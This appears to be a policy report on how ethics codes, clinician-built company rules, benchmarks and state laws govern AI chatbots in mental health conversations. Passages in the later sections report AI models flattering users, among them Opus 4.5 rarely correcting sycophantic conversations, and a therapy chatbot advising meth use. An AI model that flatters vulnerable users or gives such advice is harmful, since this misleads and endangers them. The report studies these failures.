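Ethics codes around the world share most of their broad values. The Chinese rules, like American ones, protect a client's right to make their own decisions, so Wang's team counted telling a user to leave her partner as a violation. Countries differ more in their laws and in what each profession may do.

Many US states allow doctors to hold someone in a hospital mainly because of an imminent risk of harm. Australian law also takes into account whether the person needs treatment and can make decisions, according to Shen and colleagues. A mother who asks whether a hospital can keep her son therefore needs a different answer in Sydney than in Chicago. China's Mental Health Law bars counselors from diagnosing mental disorders, which American psychologists routinely do. A company that wants its chatbot to follow "the counselor's code" has to choose which country's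 code to use.

Without such a decision, the default tends to be American. Shen's team told the models that the user was in Australia, but nearly all of them still referred to American institutions or services in some answers, including a US suicide hotline. This is probably because American material dominates their training text. A model could therefore score well on a test based on the APA's code and still give a user in Melbourne a useless hotline number.

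Developers should train the model on the shared duties and have it look up phone numbers, reporting laws and professional roles for the user's country. Applying the strictest rule everywhere would not work, because one country may require a disclosure that another forbids. Software can usually guess the country from the internet connection, but it will be wrong for some travelers, so the model should say which country its answer applies to.

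Chatbots need to handle cultural values with more care than phone numbers. The Brown study describes a client from the Global South who had broken her family's rules and was sad that this had hurt her mother. The model told her that her worth did not depend on other people's actions or words, and a psychologist objected that the reply ignored her culture and values. A model could just as easily make the opposite mistake and assume that a client accepts her family's rules, when another woman from the same town may want help getting away from them. The model can't tell from a country's ethics code which of these women is writing, so it has to ask.

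### How the APA's rules served the Defense Department

Two of the Chinese benchmark's five sources come from the state. The APA writes its own code, but the US government still influenced its ethics policy after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when psychologists advised military and CIA interrogators.

Under the APA's 1992 code, psychologists had to try to resolve any conflict between their ethical duties and the law. The 2002 revision allowed them to follow the law, regulations or "other governing legal authority" if they failed. Critics compared this to the defense of following orders, which the Nuremberg tribunal had rejected.

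In 2005 the APA set up a task force on psychological ethics and national security. Six of its nine voting members worked for or advised the military or intelligence agencies. It met for one weekend in June and concluded that psychologists could ethically support interrogations. Its report prohibited torture and cruel treatment but did not list banned techniques, and it relied on US law, which the government was then interpreting very narrowly. The APA's board adopted the report within days, without a vote by the Council of Representatives.

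In 2014 the journalist James Risen alleged that the APA had colluded with the government, and the board hired David Hoffman, of the law firm Sidley Austin, to investigate. His *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (2015) found that APA officials, chiefly the ethics director, Stephen Behnke, had coordinated with Defense Department officials to produce loose guidelines that would restrict the department no more than its own rules did.

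Hoffman concluded that the main motive was to please the department, which employed many psychologists and funded their work. He also found that the APA had mishandled ethics complaints against psychologists involved in national security, in order to protect them.

His findings were narrower than some critics had expected. He did not find that the APA had revised its code in 2002 to help interrogators. Work on the revision had begun before the attacks, although the new wording was useful to the department. He also did not find that APA officials knew about specific abuses, but he thought they had good reason to suspect them and avoided finding out.

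The people Hoffman criticized rejected his account. A task force of the APA's military psychology division argued that he had overlooked Defense Department policies that already prohibited abuse by 2005. If so, guidelines that matched the department's rules would have been stricter than he implied. In 2017, Behnke and another former APA official, along with three retired Army psychologists, sued the APA, Hoffman and his firm for defamation. Much of the litigation concerned procedure, including which court could hear the case, more than the accuracy of the report. The wording of the code and the makeup of the task force that wrote the guidelines are not in dispute, and they are enough to show that the APA gave the department's side a majority on a question about its own work.

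A model that objected to an unethical order and then carried it out would have passed a benchmark built on the American Psychological Association's 2002 code. Comparing that code with others would have exposed the problem, since in 2006 the American Medical Association and the American Psychiatric Association both told their members not to take part directly in interrogations, while the American Psychological Association still allowed it. A company that borrows from a code can make the same comparison. It should examine most closely any clauses that defer to the law or to an employer, because these let someone outside the profession decide what is ethical.

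The APA corrected its rules slowly. In 2010 it amended the code so that psychologists could no longer use the clause to justify violating human rights. After Hoffman's report, it apologized, and Behnke and several senior executives left. In August 2015 the Council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from national security interrogations, and in 2017 the APA added an explicit ban on torture to the code itself. The APA had no power over the military, but by the end of 2015 the Pentagon had sharply reduced the role of psychologists at Guantanamo Bay.

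## How AI companies use clinicians to set model behavior

AI companies take few of their detailed health rules directly from associations. They recruit individual clinicians and write the rules themselves. This is quicker than waiting for an association, and it produces rules precise enough to train and test a model on. But companies usually publish a model's scores under the rules without publishing the rules.

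### OpenAI's method

OpenAI has a Global Physician Network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practiced in 60 countries. In 2025 more than 170 of them helped the company work out how ChatGPT should answer people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the work, which led to an update of ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, on October 3.

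The update covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance, which is OpenAI's term for an attachment to ChatGPT that comes at the expense of a user's relationships, obligations or well-being. In each area OpenAI followed five steps:

1. Define the problem by mapping the kinds of harm that could occur.
2. Begin to measure it, using test conversations, real conversations and user research.
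3. Review the definitions and policies with outside experts.
4. Retrain the model and change the product around it.
5. Measure again, and repeat where needed.

OpenAI writes detailed guides that it calls taxonomies. Each covers one kind of sensitive conversation and describes desired and undesired answers. OpenAI uses them to train and grade the model. Its public model specification, the Model Spec, is much more general. It says, for example, that ChatGPT should respect users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress.

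Each clinician did one or more of four jobs: writing ideal answers to mental health prompts, analyzing the model's answers, rating the safety of answers from different models, or giving general advice. Writing ideal answers probably gave them the most direct influence, since a developer can train a model on such examples. But OpenAI had defined the problem before it asked outside experts to review the definitions, and it decided what to do with their comments.

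OpenAI published a sample reply to a user who likes talking to AI more than to real people. In it, ChatGPT thanks the user, says it wants to add to what other people offer and not replace them, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. Under the grading rule sketched earlier for the APA's advisory, the reply would earn 3 points for the question but not the 4 for encouraging contact with a specific person. ChatGPT also says it is "really glad you enjoy talking with me". The practitioners in the Brown study considered such claims of feeling deceptive when a model made them, so a different group of clinicians might have rated this reply lower.

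Some of the rules are not clinical. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it might refer imminent threats against other people to the police, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. Psychiatrists' opinions are relevant to that choice, but so are those of lawyers and users.

### Compliance before and after the update

To measure the change, OpenAI ran more than 1,000 difficult test conversations in each area, had clinicians compare the new model's answers with those of the older GPT-4o, and estimated the change in real use.

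| Area | Test score, August GPT-5 | Test score, October GPT-5 | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Fewer noncompliant answers in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% | about 80% |

OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the score of 27% does not mean that ChatGPT had mishandled 73% of ordinary conversations about delusions. Choosing cases this way makes the tests sensitive, but it also makes the next model look better by comparison, because that model's weak points may be in cases the tests don't cover.

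Another AI model checked each answer against OpenAI's own policy, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A score of 92% therefore means that this model found 92% of the answers consistent with the policy. The score does not directly measure whether the answers helped anyone.

The clinicians' ratings are better evidence of quality because they rest on clinical judgment. They cover about 1,800 answers. However, OpenAI gave only the percentage reductions, so a 40% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 30% or from 5% to 3%.

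The estimates from real use are the most relevant but the least certain. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. That was roughly 560,000 people, on the same basis as the 1.2 million who showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. Because such messages are so rare, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages would flag about 100 of them for every real case. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases.

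### Scores for later models

OpenAI added mental health and emotional reliance to the tests it runs before each release. It reports the results in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models.

The first results after the October update were slightly worse. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported that the new everyday model, GPT-5.1 Instant, scored 88.3% on mental health, down from 94.4% for the October model, and 94.5% on emotional reliance, down from 98.6%. Both scores were still far above those of the August model.

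The same document shows how much a score can depend on the test. It reports a score of 68.8% on emotional reliance for the August model, which OpenAI had scored at 50.7% two weeks earlier. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might change, and an 18-point difference for the same model is a good reason not to compare scores from different system cards.

OpenAI later switched to tests in which a simulated user continues the conversation in response to what the model writes. These tests measure the share of the model's replies that comply with policy. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) compares several generations of OpenAI's reasoning models on the same tests.

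| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.3% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 95.3% | 85.6% |

GPT-5.5 lost much of its predecessors' gains, and GPT-5.6 Sol recovered on mental health but not on self-harm. A score of 85.6% means that about one reply in seven broke the policy, though the simulated users were deliberately difficult. Training one model to follow clinicians' advice therefore doesn't ensure that a more capable successor will follow it as well.

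In August 2026 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports a statistically significant decline on the self-harm test, from 96.7% for the previous everyday model to 90.1%, which means the share of replies that broke the policy tripled. OpenAI released the model anyway, explaining that it had seen no increase in undesirable answers in trials with real users.

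That reassurance is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI's trials with real users could easily miss a real increase in bad answers. OpenAI had written in November that these trials have wide error bars, since bad answers are so rare and the trials are relatively small. However, the simulated users may behave so unlike real ones that the decline matters little in practice. OpenAI promised to investigate the discrepancy, but it decided to release first and didn't need any outside body to agree.

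OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. Two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, showed no significant change from their predecessors.

### How often the clinicians agreed

When two of OpenAI's clinicians judged whether the same answer was desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability.

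A simple model can estimate each clinician's accuracy from such a figure. The model assumes that every answer is either good or bad, that each clinician judges it correctly with probability p, and that their errors are independent. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree 75% of the time, p is about 0.85. Agreement of 71% gives about 0.82, and 77% gives about 0.87.

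If one such clinician did the grading, a model that gave only good answers would score about 85%. A model that gave good answers 92% of the time would score about 80%, because the clinician would correctly pass 85% of the good answers and wrongly pass 15% of the bad ones. Scores above 90% are therefore meaningful only if the grading is more reliable than one clinician's opinion.

Errors like these also make improvements look smaller. If the true share of bad answers fell by 60%, from 50% to 20%, the clinician would report a fall of about 42%, from 50% to about 29%. This may be one reason the clinicians found smaller improvements in most cases than OpenAI's other two measures showed. Another is that the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the baseline for the other measures was the August version of GPT-5.

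Under the same assumptions, adding graders would improve accuracy. The majority verdict of three clinicians would be right about 94% of the time, and that of five about 98%.

The assumptions are generous, however. Clinicians with similar training may make the same mistakes and so agree more often than their accuracy warrants. Agreement also depends on how common good answers are. If two clinicians each approved three-quarters of all answers at random, they would still agree 62.5% of the time. OpenAI did not publish the share of answers its clinicians approved, so outsiders cannot work out how far 75% agreement exceeds chance.

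There may also be no single right answer. One psychiatrist might want ChatGPT to tell a frightened user plainly that no aircraft is stealing his thoughts, as it does in one of OpenAI's published examples. Another might want it to ask about his fear first, without disputing the belief, because contradicting a delusion can end the conversation. Averaging the opinions of more clinicians will not settle this kind of disagreement.

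An AI grader can apply one taxonomy more consistently than clinicians apply their own judgment, but this does not resolve the disagreement among clinicians. Someone at OpenAI has to decide which view goes into the taxonomy, and the grader then marks the other view as an error.

### HealthBench and its successors

In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, the first large set of physicians' rubrics for grading chatbots' answers to realistic health questions. It contains 5,000 conversations, each with its own rubric, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who practice in 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). An expert noted in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* that models were already scoring close to 100% on older medical tests.

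The rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria, or roughly ten per conversation. They cover accuracy, completeness, communication, attention to context and whether the answer followed instructions. GPT-4.1 grades the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported that the model agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another. That is a fair result for a grader, but not a high standard if the doctors often disagreed.

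OpenAI also compared the models with physicians. Doctors could improve the answers of its September 2024 models by editing them, but by April 2025 GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, including its own. The physicians were probably also at a disadvantage because a rubric with ten criteria rewards long, thorough answers, and few doctors write to patients that way.

OpenAI now adjusts HealthBench scores for length, deducting 2.99 points from an answer for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. In OpenAI's July comparison, GPT-5.1 had the highest unadjusted score, 64.2, but its answers averaged 4,222 characters. The adjustment lowered its score by about 13 points to 50.9, the lowest of the eight models. Training a model to do well on the unadjusted test would mostly have taught it to write longer answers.

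By September 2026 the adjusted score had risen only slightly in a year, from 57.7 for GPT-5 to 58.3 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI believes the test is approaching a "noise ceiling", a point at which differences between scores no longer reflect differences between models. But recent models score about 95 on HealthBench Consensus, a subset limited to criteria that several physicians agreed on. Part of the gap must come from harder questions, but part may well come from individual doctors' preferences about what a good answer should include.

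OpenAI recommends testing newer models with HealthBench Professional, which it released in April 2026 along with a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* says the test covers consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. OpenAI selected 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and chatbots. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) notes that at least three physicians reviewed each example. This should make the rubrics more reliable than one doctor's opinion. Scores have risen from 46.2 for GPT-5 to 64.7 for GPT-6 Astra.

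*MDIA* (2026), a paper on a diagnostic system that its developers tested on HealthBench Professional, cautions that a company that sells models has a conflict of interest when it also issues the benchmark, and that such scores cannot replace clinical trials. Publishing the benchmark reduces the conflict because outside researchers can run the test themselves and object to rubrics they consider wrong. *InclusionMed* (2026), for example, includes HealthBench Professional in a collection of health benchmarks. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's taxonomies for conversations about mental health in these ways.

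### The well-being council and the rules for teenagers

On October 14, 2025, OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the council's role as advising the company, posing questions and helping define healthy interactions with AI. The council's eight members come from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*.

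ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025), citing Ars Technica, noted that the council had no specialist in suicide prevention. The omission was strange because OpenAI was already facing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Other clinicians, in the company's physician network, were working on the subject, but the post about their work does not name them.

The council has no veto. OpenAI wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it "remains accountable for the choices we make". This is honest about who decides, but it also means a member who objects to a product can do little except resign or speak out.

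In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, and this time it consulted a professional association, the APA. *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT* reports that the APA gave feedback on an early draft, while eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* describes the principles as developed "in collaboration" with the APA. The first description is safer, and it implies a much smaller role, since a company can ignore any comment on a draft.

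OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* quotes Arthur Evans, the APA's chief executive, who says that trusted adults should supervise young people's use of AI and discuss it with them. His advice to families doesn't endorse ChatGPT, but some parents will take it as approval because it appears in OpenAI's announcement about its own product.

Under the principles, ChatGPT should not engage in romantic roleplay with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for real relationships, and it should encourage teenagers to talk to parents, teachers or other trusted people. OpenAI began publishing separate test results for teenagers in August 2026. The lowest score was for eating disorders, where GPT-5.6 Sol gave acceptable answers 80.8% of the time, up from 63.5% for the previous model.

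### Anthropic's approach

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 gives Claude general principles instead of a clinical protocol. It asks Claude to consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, and then to adjust for how an AI's situation differs. The standard of care in malpractice law similarly refers to a competent professional. In both cases, someone still has to establish what that professional would do, and two graders could easily disagree.

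The constitution is firmer about emergencies. A business that builds a product on Claude can restrict what Claude talks about, but Claude should still point users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk. Users who discuss personal struggles can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, unless there are signs of risk. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while helping them find support elsewhere.

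Training turns these principles into behavior. In a post reporting tests from around November 2025, Anthropic says it rewards Claude for appropriate answers. It defines "appropriate" using human feedback and data based on its own ideas about Claude's character, with advice from in-house experts. Anthropic also includes guidance on sensitive conversations in Claude's system prompt, which it publishes.

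A separate classifier scans conversations for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction about suicide or self-harm. If it finds either, a banner shows the user a helpline for their country. The contacts come from ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of crisis services in more than 170 countries.

Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the company would rather show its helpline banner unnecessarily than miss someone who needs it. If a user dismisses the banner, it stays hidden for about two hours. The banner may also link to a tool from Koko, a nonprofit, for writing a safety plan in about five minutes. Anthropic does not send the conversation to Koko or to the helplines. This protects users' privacy, but without a warm handoff, they have to explain everything again to a counselor.

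Anthropic's scores depend on the type of test. When a single message showed clear risk, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time. In longer conversations it did so in 86% of scenarios, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. Anthropic also had the models take over real conversations, some of which had already gone wrong. Opus 4.5 did well in 91% of these and Opus 4.1 in 36%. These figures cannot be compared with OpenAI's because each company wrote its own tests and its own definition of a good answer.

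Anthropic is also taking advice from the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP), which is bringing together clinicians, researchers and people who have experienced suicidal thoughts to advise on how Claude should handle conversations about suicide. Anthropic plans to use the advice in training, product design and testing. Associations rarely advise an AI company this directly. IASP convenes the experts, whereas OpenAI convenes its own physician network. Anthropic does not promise to follow the advice, and the public will be able to judge IASP's influence only if IASP or Anthropic publishes the recommendations.

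### Recruited experts compared with associations

AI companies can act faster than professional associations. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and had updated it with clinicians' help by October 3. An association needs months to write an advisory and years to revise an ethics code, while a company can retest every new model against its taxonomies. This speed is a large advantage for a product that changes several times a year.

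The companies are also ahead on precision, because their rules have to work in training. The APA asks for features that reduce dependence, while OpenAI had to decide what a reply to a dependent user should look like and grade more than 1,000 examples. It could do this partly because it has its users' conversations. An association sees only those that patients, journalists or lawyers bring to it, and might not know which problems are common.

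**Independence.** A company chooses its experts, decides which questions to ask them and controls what it publishes. This matters even if the clinicians are honest. If OpenAI asks 170 clinicians to choose the better of two replies, it will learn which reply they prefer, but not whether they think ChatGPT should be counseling that user at all. An association can raise that question unprompted, as the APA did, though associations have financial interests of their own.

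Associations usually publish their guidance, and sometimes a draft. Outside groups could comment on the APA's draft ethics code, but not on OpenAI's taxonomies. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) complained that the November 2025 system card gave "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contained beyond the names of the categories.

Some secrecy is reasonable because companies could train on published test questions and users could look for ways around published rules. These risks justify withholding the test conversations and perhaps the details of what triggers a safeguard. They are a much weaker reason to withhold the description of a good answer to someone who is lonely or delusional.

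Neither arrangement provides much accountability. A psychologist who gives a patient dangerous advice can lose a license, but advising a company on a rubric does not make the model's users the psychologist's patients. The APA also cannot be made to pay damages for a bad recommendation in an advisory. The company is the easiest party to hold responsible because it makes the final decision, but outsiders would need to see its rules to know whether it followed them.

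The companies have also reached different conclusions. Google and OpenAI, for example, differed on whether a chatbot should keep talking to a user at high risk of suicide. Recruiting good clinicians may improve each company's answers without producing a common standard. An association could more credibly settle such questions for the whole industry, though it would need the companies' data to do so well.

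A company could combine the two approaches by publishing its taxonomies, reporting how often clinicians disagreed on each rule, and letting an association choose clinicians to grade a random sample of answers. The company could then work as quickly as before, but it would no longer choose both the rules and the graders.

### Allen Frances's case for regulation

Companies have practical reasons for doing this work themselves. Dangerous conversations are rare and hard to detect, and the only way to find out whether a change helped is to measure, adjust and measure again. Anthropic adds that users' intentions are often ambiguous, so the right response is not always clear. Both companies say chatbots should guide people toward human help.

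Allen Frances, a psychiatrist who led the work on the fourth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, does not trust AI companies to set model behavior, even when they consult clinicians. On October 14, 2025, the day OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, he, Charles Reynolds and George Alexopoulos published "Medical Morality vs Chatbot Morality" in *Psychiatric Times*. They argue that companies designed chatbots to keep users engaged, which makes the chatbots sycophantic and therefore dangerous for people with severe mental illness. They dismiss OpenAI's hiring of its first psychiatrist as "window dressing" and want mental health associations to lobby strongly for regulation.

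Their demands include putting truthfulness ahead of engagement, testing reality instead of validating dangerous beliefs, testing for safety before release, and fully reporting harm. They write that companies had not asked mental health professionals how to avoid harming psychiatric patients. This was no longer true of OpenAI, because its clinicians had been working for months, but the company did not publish their results until two weeks later.

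Those results are evidence against the charge of window dressing, since a company that cared only about appearances could have hired a psychiatrist without changing the model. Clinicians who compared the answers found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones, and OpenAI's sample reply about the aircraft includes the reality testing that Frances wanted.

His argument about incentives is stronger. When Anthropic had its models take over older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, compared with 37% for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that Anthropic had trained to push back more. Anthropic said that users can find this pushback excessive and that it had reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. It described the result as a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. Opus 4.5 did very well on Anthropic's other sycophancy tests, so this result doesn't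 prove that it generally flatters people. But in this case, what users like differs from what a clinician might advise, and the company decided how much weight to give each.

OpenAI's release in August 2026 supports Frances's demand for testing before release more than his complaint that companies ignore clinicians. OpenAI ran its self-harm test, found a significant decline and published the number. But it had no outside rule for how large a decline should delay a release. Neither its clinicians nor the APA could impose one, which is why Frances wants the associations to take their case to lawmakers.

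## Laws that bring professional standards to chatbots

Frances wanted mental health associations to lobby for regulation, and some were already doing so. Utah, Nevada, Illinois and California passed laws on mental health or companion chatbots in 2025. These laws apply professional standards mainly by protecting licenses and titles. None requires a chatbot to follow a named guideline, so companies still choose most of the clinical content.

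| Law | In force | Main rule | Penalty | Clinical standard in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, HB 452 | May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI | Up to $2,500 per violation | Clinical best practices, as part of an optional legal defense |
| Nevada, AB 406 | July 2025 | Companies may not claim that their AI can provide professional mental health care | Up to $15,000 per violation | None |
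| Illinois, HB 1806 | August 2025 | Only licensed people may provide therapy | Up to $10,000 per violation | None |
| California, AB 489 | January 2026 | AI may not imply that a licensed person is giving the advice | Injunctions and licensing boards' other powers | None |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Companion chatbots need a suicide protocol | Private suits for at least $1,000 per violation | "Evidence-based methods", undefined |

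### Therapy reserved for licensed people

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars companies from offering therapy to the public, "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. A therapist may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it.

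The Act defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". That is broad enough to cover a chatbot that teaches an anxious user a breathing exercise. But the Act exempts public self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. This exemption clearly covers a book about breathing exercises, but it is less clear whether it covers a chatbot that asks what the user is worried about and adapts the exercise to her answer.

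A company can reduce its risk by never using the word "therapy". The Act therefore most affects companies that openly offer treatment, including those that built their products with clinicians, and least affects general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

The Act came from a professional association, the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers. NASW-Illinois (2025) called the bill its own initiative when the state Senate passed it 56 to 0. The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (2025), which can impose the fines, described it as a collaboration between the department, legislators and the association. To show the danger, the department cited a news report of a therapy chatbot that recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict.

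That reply was dangerous, but a rule against bad advice would also have covered it. The legislature instead reserved the work for license holders, whom the association represents. The definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, presumably because a different law governs them. Read literally, the law would stop psychiatrists from offering therapy, which the legislature surely did not intend.

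The Act has no exception for research either. A university that wanted to test a therapy chatbot in Chicago would have to argue that it was not offering therapy to the public. A later bill in the Illinois General Assembly would add a limited exemption for clinical research.

Nevada's law concerns what companies claim about their products. Utah's more permissive law allows mental health chatbots but restricts how their makers handle users' data and advertise in the conversation. A company also gains a defense in some licensing cases if it files a safety policy with the state and follows it. The policy must explain how licensed therapists take part in development and how the company follows clinical best practices. Of these laws, Utah's gives companies the most natural reason to use association guidelines, because they would need to cite some standard to defend their practices.

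### False credentials

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 11, 2025, is much narrower. It bans any term in an AI product's advertising or "functionality" that "indicates or implies" that a licensed human is providing the care or advice. It also extends California's existing rules on professional titles to companies that develop or deploy AI.

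The second provision covers a case that the first does not, in which a chatbot claims a license without implying that a human is typing. An example would be a chatbot that called itself "a licensed AI psychologist." Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, so a chatbot that signed 40 messages "Dr. Lee, MD" would commit 40 violations.

The California Medical Association and a union, SEIU California, sponsored the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) lists associations of psychologists, family therapists, dentists, nurses and nurse practitioners among the supporters and lists no opponents. The Assembly had passed the bill 79 to 0. Physicians and nurse practitioners often fight over who may treat patients, but a ban on fake credentials protects both groups and costs an honest company almost nothing.

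Enforcement is more awkward because each profession's licensing board has jurisdiction over claims to belong to that profession. A chatbot that claimed to be a nurse, a physician and a psychologist in one conversation would fall under three boards, and any of them could seek a court order. In December 2025 the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) set out modest first steps, including an article in the board's newsletter and a new enforcement code.

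AB 489 is the easiest of these laws to turn into a test, for the same reason that the APA's recommendation against invented credentials is easy to test. But a chatbot could fully comply with the law and still tell someone to stop taking a heart medicine.

### California's suicide protocol

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) comes closer to regulating the advice itself. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet "a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer service bots, most video game characters and simple voice assistants.

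The operator of a companion chatbot must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must publish its details. Under the protocol, the operator must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. At least every three hours, the operator must also remind users it knows are minors to take a break. From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

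The California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025) describes the bill as it stood in July 2025, when it would have required more than the final law does. The table compares the two versions.

| July 2025 version | Final law |
|---|---|
| Tell every user at the start, and every three hours, that the chatbot is AI | Tell users only if a reasonable person would be misled; three-hour reminders only for known minors |
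| Take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and encouragement to use the chatbot more | Dropped |
| Undergo regular independent audits and publish a summary | Dropped |
| Report how often users showed signs of suicidal thoughts | Report how often the operator issued a crisis referral |
| Report how often the chatbot raised suicide | Report what the operator does to prevent this |

TechNet, a technology industry group, had argued that the definition of a companion chatbot was too vague. It asked, for example, whether a chatbot that conducts a mock job interview meets a user's social needs. It also warned that private lawsuits would punish trivial faults, such as a glitch that delayed a three-hour reminder. The legislature kept the phrase about social needs and the provision allowing private lawsuits.

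Support for SB 243 shifted as the bill's text changed. In July, the AAP's California branch and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, backed the bill, according to the California Legislature. By September, the AAP branch had withdrawn its support, as KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025) reported. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which had opposed the bill, later supported it. CalMatters (2025) reported that Common Sense Media turned to a stricter bill, AB 1064. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on October 13, the day he signed SB 243.

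The pediatricians' withdrawal made their objection public, but the bill passed the Assembly 59 to 1. An association that helps write a law can lose control of the text in the final weeks, and by then its endorsement has already helped the bill advance.

SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that the law does not define "evidence-based" or "suicidal ideation".

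Clinicians use tested methods to assess suicide risk. The Columbia scale, for example, is a series of questions that starts with whether the person has wished to be dead and goes on to plans and attempts. But the scale relies on answers to direct questions, while a chatbot's classifier has to interpret remarks such as "I'm so done with everything", which could also be about homework. Evidence that the scale works therefore doesn't show that the classifier works.

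The vagueness could also distort the annual reports. Suppose two chatbots each have a million users, of whom 1,500 are having suicidal thoughts. The first chatbot's classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, so it issues about 11,300 referrals. The second catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.1%, so it issues about 1,900. The first company found 450 more people in danger, but its users would appear about six times as likely to be suicidal. To be useful, the reports would need to include the error rates of every operator's classifier.

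### How two companies filled the gap

Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) covers the company's chatbot, Pi, and cites the California law. Inflection dated it December 22, ten days before the law took effect. When Pi detects suicidal content, it acknowledges the user's distress, encourages the user to seek support and lists local crisis services. It also interrupts conversations that could encourage suicide, and it may pause the conversation so the user takes a break.

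Anthropic's published protocol for Claude does not name SB 243, but it includes a warning like the one the law requires, that the service may not suit minors. Anthropic also shows its crisis banner to users who ask how to help someone else. Claude is supposed to remain supportive and encourage the user to contact other people. The protocol gives clinical reasons for this, such as reducing isolation and making sure people feel heard.

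Anthropic refers to "evidence-based frameworks", in-house expertise and outside partners, and Inflection promises to adopt new evidence-based methods as they appear. Neither protocol names a guideline, questionnaire or study, or gives an error rate, although Anthropic's links to a separate post about its tests.

The two companies have also made different choices about whether a chatbot should keep talking to a user in crisis. SB 243 appears to allow either approach, which is probably wise, since nobody has run a trial that would settle the matter. But the legislature could still have required each company to cite the evidence for its choice.

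### Bills in 2026

State legislators introduced about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and governors had signed 16 of them when the Virginia Division of Legislative Services counted them for *AI Chatbots* (2026). The study recommends that Virginia's legislature try again with a bill that regulates design features rather than content, requires companies to be transparent, and includes a review of whether the law worked.

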